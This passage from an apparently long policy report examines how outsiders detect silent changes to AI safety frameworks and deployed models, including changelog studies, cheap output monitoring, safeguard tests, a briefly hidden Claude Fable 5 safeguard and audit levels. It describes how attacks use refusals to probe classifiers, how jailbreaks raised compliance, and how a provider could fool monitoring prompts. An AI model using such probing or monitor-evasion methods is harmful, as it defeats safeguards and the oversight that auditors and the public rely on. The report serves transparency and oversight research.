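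Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and without those cases the share is 70%. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If each of those counts as a strengthening, slightly less than half of all the changes were weakenings. But a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one, because a company could add ten commitments about paperwork and drop one about when it will stop.

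Companies were also less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes the companies didn't mention at all, the figures are 33% and 30%. Most of the gap on the strict reading comes from partly announced changes, which made up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

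### Why redlines work best

A redline is a marked-up comparison that shows every word inserted or deleted between two versions. Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes redlines, and it did so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu gave those five a silent revision rate of zero by definition and kept them out of the pooled figures.

Zhu tested that assumption by tracing the update from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. The update made five material changes, four weakenings and one addition, and the redline marked all five. On the strict reading, someone who had only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed two of them. One concerned how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, and the other concerned which models it compares an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover that model.

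Anthropic described version 3.1 as "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. This need not contradict Zhu's count, because a change can be material in Zhu's sense and still be small. But it shows why written summaries lose information, since their writers decide what to mention and tend to describe the changes they set out to make. A redline doesn't depend on that judgement, because software produces it by comparing the two texts.

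A redline shows which words changed but leaves readers to interpret the changes. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework marked 15 passages, six of them editorial, and did not indicate which of the others loosened anything. Anthropic also published a redline in May 2025, when it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from its security standard, but readers could not tell from it how many employees the new wording covered. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, and one might have marked almost every line. It explained its reasons for the revision at length in a blog post, which grouped the changes under three headings.

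The other forms of account did not differ clearly. The strict rate was 70% for revisions that companies explained in prose and 61% for those with an itemised changelog, a gap that could easily be chance with so few revisions. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items matters more than the length of the account. The strict rate tended to be lower for accounts with more items, with a rank correlation of −0.58, compared with −0.24 for length in words. But with only eight revisions, the correlation with item count could also be chance, and it falls close to zero (−0.13) after dividing the number of items by the number of material changes they had to cover.

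Readers who have both versions of a framework can make their own redline with free software, so it is at least as important for a company to keep old versions online as to write a good changelog.

### Files that change or disappear

Companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number, so two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a month apart may hold different documents without knowing it. Zhu found nine such replacements by comparing saved copies, and most were harmless. OpenAI changed some punctuation, Microsoft repaired broken text, and Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", an abbreviation used for government AI safety institutes, from the organisations it said had helped choose the topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu did not count this change as material.

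Only one file contained material changes. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025, and by 28 March a different text had the same label. The original covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The replacement no longer covered models that only match them. Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model, replacing "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario".

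Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, its legal document in California, has the opposite problem. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the earlier three were no longer on the portal that hosts the framework when Zhu collected the files. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories to fit its evolving threat models and capability assessments. Without the old text, a reader can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

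Anthropic could easily fix this. It keeps every numbered version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) links to an archive of all its past goals. The missing versions matter more than they would for a voluntary document. When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it wrote that California's SB 53 ensures that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its plans for security audits from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found a looser counterpart in the compliance framework, which states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The announcement of version 3.0 did not connect the two.

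### How reliable are the figures?

Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disagreements and knew which result would be interesting. No other person coded the documents. Models from the same family may misread a document in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people would be.

In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was material was 0.94 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

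When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate fell further because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which doesn't affect the strict rate. The finding that most changes were not clearly announced is therefore more reliable than the exact share that went unmentioned. Both rates were also lower when Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, with a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%.

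Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the companies under study. Its two revisions have a combined strict rate of 62%, compared with 66% for the other five companies. The difference does not suggest a large bias in Anthropic's favour, though only human coders could rule one out.

Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings, and a standard test puts the probability of such a large gap arising by chance at about 2%. But the test treats every change as independent, and one team usually writes a single account that covers dozens of changes. Zhu warns about this problem when comparing prose with itemised changelogs, and it applies here too. The individual revisions provide better support, since weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight. However, several of those comparisons involve few changes, and OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings.

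Zhu had no comparable figures for other regulated documents, such as safety plans in aviation. Perhaps 64% is normal for changelogs of any kind.

A company may leave changes out of its changelog without meaning to hide them. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy would explain such gaps, because specialists in a large organisation each see only part of what has changed. It would not explain why changes that weaken the framework are left out more often. Zhu thinks that pattern fits decoupling, a term sociologists use when the rules an organisation displays to outsiders come to differ from what it does. A more innocent explanation is that the people who write the changelog may just be keener to describe the new measures they have been working on.

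### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. For its research threshold, Google DeepMind might report that it had removed the example of a doubling and added a requirement of actual use, and that both edits made the threshold harder to reach.

Existing rules require less. California's SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification, and the EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either with a paragraph about general themes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after, but these are too few revisions to show yet whether the law has made companies' accounts of their changes more complete.

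The duty to disclose material changes would take little work, since a company that has just revised a document has both versions and knows what it meant to do. The harder part would be deciding which changes are material. The company would make that decision and could leave out embarrassing changes, though anyone with both versions could then point to the omission. It can also be hard to tell whether a change makes a rule stricter, as with Meta's switch from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

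Publishing a redline would not necessarily satisfy the duty, although Zhu says it would do so automatically. A redline does not specify the direction of a change, and a company could hide one important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. Publishing a list of changes with the redline would work better, because readers could use the list to see where to look and the redline to check that the list was complete.

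The EU's AI Office already receives every framework update from companies that have signed the Code, so it could calculate each company's silent revision rate now, without a new rule.

### Watching the documents from outside

The best-known monitor of AI companies' safety policies is the AI Policy Watchtower, run by the Midas Project. It logs edits to the companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. According to Gallagher, the Watchtower also tracks apparent violations, such as the disputed one involving Google's Deep Think update. It explains individual cases but does not calculate how much change goes unannounced.

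In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several voluntary commitments from its website. The company had made them with the Biden administration in 2023, and they included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic appears to have given no notice of the deletion, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*.

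Software can do much of this work. A program downloads each document on a schedule, saves a dated copy, extracts the text and compares it with the previous copy. It marks any passages that differ, and a person judges whether the changes matter. Open Terms Archive has done this twice a day since November 2025 for 56 documents from 12 generative AI services. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) has released a tool for comparing more than 20,000 policy documents from over 300 technology companies. Both projects concentrate on rules for users, such as terms of service, but the same method would work for safety frameworks.

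An archive contains only the versions it saved. Daily checks of Meta's framework would have caught the replacement in March 2025, but a monitor that started in April would have recorded the new text as the original. Documents behind a login are harder to monitor, as are edits that a company makes and reverses between two checks.

Automated comparison also flags many trivial changes. In July 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial monitor, flagged 251 changed sentences in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Many were corrections to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and none appeared to alter the safety findings. A reader who gets alerts like this every week may start to skim them, much as the staff in Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios react more slowly after repeated false alarms.

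A knowledgeable reader therefore still has to go through the differences. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz worked from a marked-up comparison of two versions of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The cuts included material that had once filled two whole sections, on loving humanity and on being curious. OpenAI had described this as deleting style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Software could find the deleted words, but questioning OpenAI's description of them took a reader who cared about the subject.

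### When the text and the practice differ

A company can change its published commitments without changing what it does. After the Midas Project reported the deletions from Anthropic's website, co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). If so, the edit left outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to but had no immediate effect on its work.

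Practice can also change while the text stays the same. When OpenAI extended its internal monitoring in August 2026, its Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025, so someone who compared only the published versions that month would have seen no change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to the company's computing needs. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described several stricter practices, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

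In that case OpenAI was tightening its safeguards, so the comparison would have made the company look less careful than it was. The same gap can also hide a loosening, as critics believe it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. If a company's staff gradually stopped running a test its framework promised, and nobody edited the sentence promising it, Zhu would have coded that commitment as retained.

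## Can outsiders detect a change in a deployed model by querying it?

A company can change its product without editing any published document, so some researchers test the product itself. They send a model the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers. The newest methods can detect very small changes to a model for a few dollars a year or less. But they don't show whether a change affected a safeguard, and they miss changes to safeguards that act only on rare requests.

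### Early attempts to track ChatGPT

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their best-known result, the share of prime numbers that GPT-4 recognised as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they added composite numbers, the March version tended to call numbers prime and the June version tended to call them composite. A test with only composite numbers would therefore have shown a large improvement. Chen and colleagues later tested an equal mix and found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about the same as guessing. The original test had detected a real change in behaviour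 but exaggerated the loss of ability.

OpenAI had openly labelled the March and June versions as different, so the study did not look for silent changes. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin checked whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models were serving the versions Meta had published. They sent the same prompts to their own copy of the model and to each company's endpoint, the address through which customers' software queries a model. If both run the same model, answers from the two sources should differ no more than repeated answers from one source do. Of the 31 endpoints, 11 failed this test.

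Outsiders have no copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, so they can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. To find out when a change happened, they have to test often, which gets expensive if each test needs many long answers. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking log-probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and the method tracks these log-probabilities for changes. If an update lowers the probability of a certain first word from 62% to 60%, someone would have to read thousands of answers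 to notice, but the log-probability changes immediately.

The method has five steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The API returns the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens with their log-probabilities.
2. Repeat this in each of the two periods to be compared, because the numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed. The researchers' tests used ten replies per period.
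3. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Calculate how far each token's average has moved, ignoring the direction, and take the mean of those distances. This is the test statistic, S.
5. Shuffle all the replies, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate S again. Do this many times. If very few random splits give an S as large as the real one, conclude that something changed.

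With n tokens, whose averages are a₁ to aₙ in the first period and b₁ to bₙ in the second, the statistic is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

Suppose three tokens average −0.20, −2.10 and −3.00 in one week and −0.25, −1.90 and −3.20 in the next. The distances are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.20, so S, their average, is 0.15. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value that high, chance is an unlikely explanation. This last step, a permutation test, doesn't require the researcher to know in advance how much the numbers normally fluctuate.

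Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models and 58 altered versions of each, made by fine-tuning the model, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. Their accuracy measure, the AUC, is the chance that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher S than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
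|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its cost. It was also much more sensitive to some changes. It could detect the deletion of about one in a thousand of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing could detect deletions only when half the weights were gone. Log-probability tracking usually detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but had more trouble with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power and alters the weights far less.

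### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They monitored some endpoints for only part of that period, so the table gives the total observation time for each provider.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Total observation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
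| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, so nobody has confirmed what these changes were. One at Chutes was probably trivial, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

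The zero for OpenAI is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. To avoid false alarms in the live monitoring, the researchers replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule could miss changes the laboratory test would have caught.

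Because the rule compares only neighbouring days, it also has the weakness that causes bio-creep. The researchers could reduce this problem with little extra work by adding a fixed baseline, such as saved replies from the first week.

### Prompts on which two answers nearly tie

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log-probabilities. None of the 189 monitored endpoints came from Anthropic or Google. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes a method that needs only the text of the answers.

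The method relies on border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens of the reply have almost the same probability. To find them, the researchers send an endpoint many very short prompts, three times each, and keep those that don't always get the same reply. They then record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a fixed baseline. For each later check, they send those five prompts three times each and compare the replies with the baseline.

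Checks work best at a low temperature. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of token. At a high temperature, the model often picks tokens with lower scores, but as the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the token with the highest score. On most prompts the leading token is well ahead, so a small change to the model doesn't change the reply. But if two tokens are tied, even the smallest change puts one ahead, and a model at low temperature then picks that one nearly every time.

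Suppose an update puts one of two tied tokens 0.01 ahead in score. At a temperature of 1, the model picks that token 50.2% of the time, which is almost impossible to distinguish from a tie. It picks the token 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.01, and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.001. The researchers proved that as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt becomes extremely sensitive to almost any change, while an untied prompt becomes useless for detecting changes.

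Exact ties are very rare in theory, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations in the calculation can change which of two close tokens scores higher. The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints, or 78% if they allowed the model some reasoning before its answer. To save money, they excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so they did not test the most expensive frontier models.

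On nine altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Among methods that also need only text, the next best reached 0.88 and cost $67. Three replies to one prompt would not be enough, because a model perfectly tied between two replies gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is about one in a thousand (0.25⁵).

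In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. This confirms that the method can detect a real replacement, but this was a much larger change than the subtle ones in the laboratory tests.

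### A change, a safeguard change and a loss of safety

Both methods test for any change in the model's output. They don't test whether a safeguard changed or whether the system became less safe, which are separate questions that need different evidence. The table applies all three questions to some hypothetical changes.

| Event | Did anything change? | Did a safeguard change? | Did safety get worse? | Would these monitors notice? |
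|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model moves to new chips | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| New weights make refusals more reliable | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| New weights make refusals less reliable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A classifier raises fewer false alarms and stops just as many attacks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone switches a classifier off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The monitors would miss both classifier changes because they send only short, harmless prompts. A filter for biological weapons does not affect the reply to a prompt like the letter "x", so even the most sensitive monitor could not detect whether the filter is on.

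The tests can also flag an update when only the hardware has changed. The same model can produce slightly different numbers on different chips, or when the server processes a request alongside different ones. The tests allow for random fluctuation, but a move to new chips can cause a lasting shift. Chauvin and colleagues think providers should disclose such shifts anyway, since they can affect research results and customers' software. For someone monitoring safeguards, though, most would be false alarms.

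A monitor also sees only the version that its own account receives. If a company tests a weaker safeguard on 5% of accounts, a researcher with one account has a 5% chance of being in the trial. The researcher would need 59 accounts to have a 95% chance that at least one is in the trial (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95), and many companies restrict the use of multiple accounts.

Routing can hide a change in the same way. When Anthropic's August 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days on average. This estimate assumes that the error affected requests at random, but it did not.

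Consumer apps are harder to monitor than APIs. An app adds its own system prompt, memory and tools, so an API monitor can miss changes to the app, as it would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. App users also generally can't set the temperature or see log-probabilities. They could use the method in *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), which compares the style of many generated texts, such as their emotional tone and range of vocabulary. The method distinguished different language models, but the researchers generated 2,000 fictional reviews from each OpenAI model, as well as news stories and tweets, which is a lot to collect by hand from an app.

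Providers can make monitoring harder, on purpose or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which raised the cost of one-token checks. Two of the endpoints in the border-input study hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first reasoning token. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep sending the old replies, but it would risk being exposed by a researcher who varied the prompts.

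### Testing the safeguards directly

To learn whether a safeguard changed, a researcher has to send requests that activate it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this on a small scale in 2023, asking each model 100 sensitive questions. The share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% in March to 5% in June. When they added a well-known jailbreak, the share fell from 78% to 31%. These results are more informative about safety than the prime-number test because they measure the behaviour the safeguard is supposed to control.

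A useful set of test requests would include both attacks and harmless questions on similar subjects, such as how vaccines work. As with Fable 5's biology classifier, a drop in refusals alone would not show whether the safeguard had become more precise or weaker. Someone also has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, which may take an expert in subjects like virology.

Combining these tests with a cheap monitor makes it easier to tell which part of the system changed. If refusals change while the replies to "x" stay the same, the cause is probably a classifier, a routing rule or another layer outside the model. If both change on the same day, new weights are more likely. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their monitor to trigger more thorough tests. But for safeguards, researchers should also run the thorough tests on a fixed schedule, because a change to a classifier would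 not trigger the monitor.

Safeguards can also distort ordinary ability tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell from second place (93.18%) to 94th (55.56%) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the article, Anthropic's safeguards make the model's abilities impossible to measure directly. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks its safeguards redirected to Claude Opus 4.8. The testers could separate these results because they knew which model had answered. With only the combined score of 22.0%, they could not have distinguished a weaker model from a broader safeguard.

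### Why researchers may hesitate to test

Sending the letter "x" is unlikely to raise suspicion, but hundreds of requests about pathogens look just like an attack. Companies' terms usually forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a company may suspend the researcher's account, which interrupts the series of measurements. If the company instead applies stricter checks to that account, the researcher may record a tightening of safeguards that no other user experiences.

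In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that companies' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety testing, because some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules or suspend their accounts. Special access programmes for researchers help, but the company chooses who may join and may turn down the people it least wants to hear from.

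US law gave these researchers little specific protection at the time. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles, such as account suspensions, did not come from that ban.

Outsiders who test a model may also have to pay for blocked requests. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Fable 5 has written anything. The charge applies to requests involving biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, or advanced AI development. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but a researcher who repeats a large set of biology questions every week would also pay it for any that are blocked this way.

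Outsiders can still run large tests. Franco's comparison of three Claude models, for example, used 7,826 harmful requests. But it captured each model at only one point in time, and a researcher watching for gradual erosion would have to repeat such a test many times under the same conditions.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Outside testing is hardest when a safeguard is designed to be invisible to users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one such safeguard, for requests about developing advanced language models, and did not mention it in the launch announcement. The announcement did list classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). In all three areas, a blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice.

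The original system card disclosed the hidden safeguard. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. According to the card, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would keep answering. Anthropic could make those answers less effective by changing the prompt, applying a small amount of extra training or using steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal calculations as it runs. It expected the affected requests to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

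Researchers objected, including some who usually support Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that the company had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. According to a changelog entry dated 11 June in Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), these requests now go to an Opus model, as requests in the other restricted areas do. Users of Anthropic's apps see which model answered, and business customers get a message with the category of the refusal.

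The changelog records that the safeguard's behaviour changed but omits that the first version was invisible to users. The revised card no longer contains the original passage, and a later section states only that the first version modified the model's abilities while it ran. Someone who read only the revised card would miss the main reason for the controversy, which is still recorded in copies such as Willison's.

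Anthropic had a security reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find ways around it, according to the company's statement in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that many automated attacks rewrite a request repeatedly, using each refusal to guide the next attempt. The UK AI Security Institute used this approach to find ways past Anthropic's classifiers. An answer that is just slightly worse gives the attacker much less information than a refusal does.

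Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. If attackers can probe a classifier, it probably has to block a wider range of requests to be as hard to get around as one they can't probe.

Keeping safeguards secret hinders auditors as well as attackers. The LessWrong post points out that users can't report a false alarm they never see, and that a company could quietly extend a hidden safeguard to more subjects. Users might notice that the model had become worse at some tasks, but they would not know why. The post also raises the question of why Anthropic did not use hidden safeguards against cyberattacks if they are so much harder to defeat.

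Suppose Anthropic had not disclosed the safeguard, and an outsider suspected that it existed. Replies to "x" would not have helped. Requests chosen at random from ordinary traffic would have triggered the safeguard only about once in 3,300 attempts, based on Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. The outsider would have had to give Fable 5 many AI development tasks and show that it did worse than it should. If the safeguard lowered the success rate from 70% to 60%, the outsider would have needed about 350 tasks for each of the two versions, by the standard formula. But only selected partners could use the unrestricted version, Mythos 5. Without access to it, the outsider could not have ruled out that the model was simply worse at this kind of work.

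Now that Anthropic has made the safeguard visible, anyone with an account can check for changes simply by sending the same set of AI-development questions every month and counting how many go to another model. A rising count would suggest that the safeguard had become broader, and a falling count that it had become narrower or weaker.

Anthropic's documents provide another check, though a weak one. In June, the system card's examples of restricted work were pretraining pipelines, systems for training a model across many computers, and the design of AI chips. By the autumn, the examples on Anthropic's help page left out pretraining pipelines but included low-level software for certain unusual chips. Both lists give only examples, so the restriction may have stayed the same. Repeated testing with questions about pretraining pipelines and this chip software could settle whether it changed.

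The help page also shows that the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms at the same time. It says the August update of the biology classifier took effect on Anthropic's own services on 6 August and was to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms later. A researcher who compared Fable 5 on two of these platforms that week might have found that they blocked different requests, even though the model had not changed.

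### What published system prompts reveal

A published system prompt gives outsiders the exact wording of one safeguard layer, so they can see a new or deleted rule without inferring it from thousands of answers. But a company can add instructions that never appear in the published file, as Grok's July 2025 incident showed. The hidden Fable 5 safeguard could also change the prompt for certain requests only, which a standard prompt on a website would not reveal. And no system prompt contains a classifier's settings or the rules for monitoring accounts.

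Some outsiders ask a chatbot to recite its instructions and compare the result with the published text. This can reveal missing sections, but the model may leave things out or invent them. A more reliable check is to run the published prompt through the API on the same model and compare many answers with those from the company's app. A consistent difference would mean that something else, such as unpublished instructions, a tool or another classifier, is affecting the app, but it would not show which.

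System prompts matter more for safety when they make up for a weakness in the model. In tests before Fable 5's release, Anthropic found that the underlying model had become worse at responding to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and saw room for improvement in parts of child safety. Updates to the chat app's system prompt largely dealt with both problems, and the company said it would address them through training in future models. Businesses that use the model through the API write their own prompts, so they don't automatically get these updates. If Anthropic later removed the added instructions, readers of the published prompt could see the deletion but would not know whether better training had made the instructions unnecessary.

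In that case, outsiders could run a controlled experiment that is impossible with most other safeguards. They could use the API to run the same test conversations on the same model, once with the old prompt and once with the new one, and compare the answers. If the answers were equally safe, the deleted lines were probably no longer needed for those conversations. If the answers were less safe without the lines, outsiders would have direct evidence that the edit weakened a safeguard, at least in the API. They would need to run the experiment while the model was still available, and with an account that the company had not suspended for sending the test conversations.

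## Who could be given access to changes that are invisible from outside?

Only an AI developer's records and employees can reveal how many safety alerts its staff read last month, or how many exceptions they made to a permission rule. Outsiders can't learn this by querying the model. They can learn it if the company invites them in, a regulator demands documents, or an employee comes forward. All three routes were in use by December 2026, but the companies still controlled the deepest access.

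### What an audit can establish

An auditor checks a company's claims against evidence the public can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors can examine | Time covered | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with classifiers on and off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Gaps between the documents and actual practice |
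| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Several months or more, with some continuous monitoring | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | All models, detailed logs, internal safety discussions and any decision | Several years, continuously | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring tools |
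| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit covers a very short period. The auditors can see what a classifier blocks that week, but they largely accept what the company tells them about its own practices. If the company had written in a system card that staff reviewed every serious alert, but staff had stopped doing so, the auditors would probably not find out.

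AAL-2 auditors would have a better chance, because they read escalation logs, rerun some of the company's tests and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They also check that they are examining the model customers use, but they see only samples. Suppose a company made 1,000 changes to its safeguards in a year, and ten of them did serious damage. Auditors who examined 50 changes at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). They would be more likely to find gradual weakening by comparing the current settings with those of a year earlier.

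AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors would follow a company closely over a long period. They would review major decisions, including safety exceptions, as the company made them. Software would alert them to changes in a model's behaviour, and a certification would lapse automatically after a material change.

Continuous access matters most for temporary changes. If a company loosens an alert threshold for 30 days, an auditor who checks on one random day of the year has an 8% chance of catching it. Twelve random checks raise the chance to about 64%. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

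In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if companies and funders soon began to invest heavily.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues, and that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

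METR's researchers could therefore ask about alert thresholds or classifier settings. Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs access to how its safeguards work, along with expertise, independence and freedom to publish (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). But METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Without customer data, it may be unable to judge whether a classifier makes the right decisions on real conversations.

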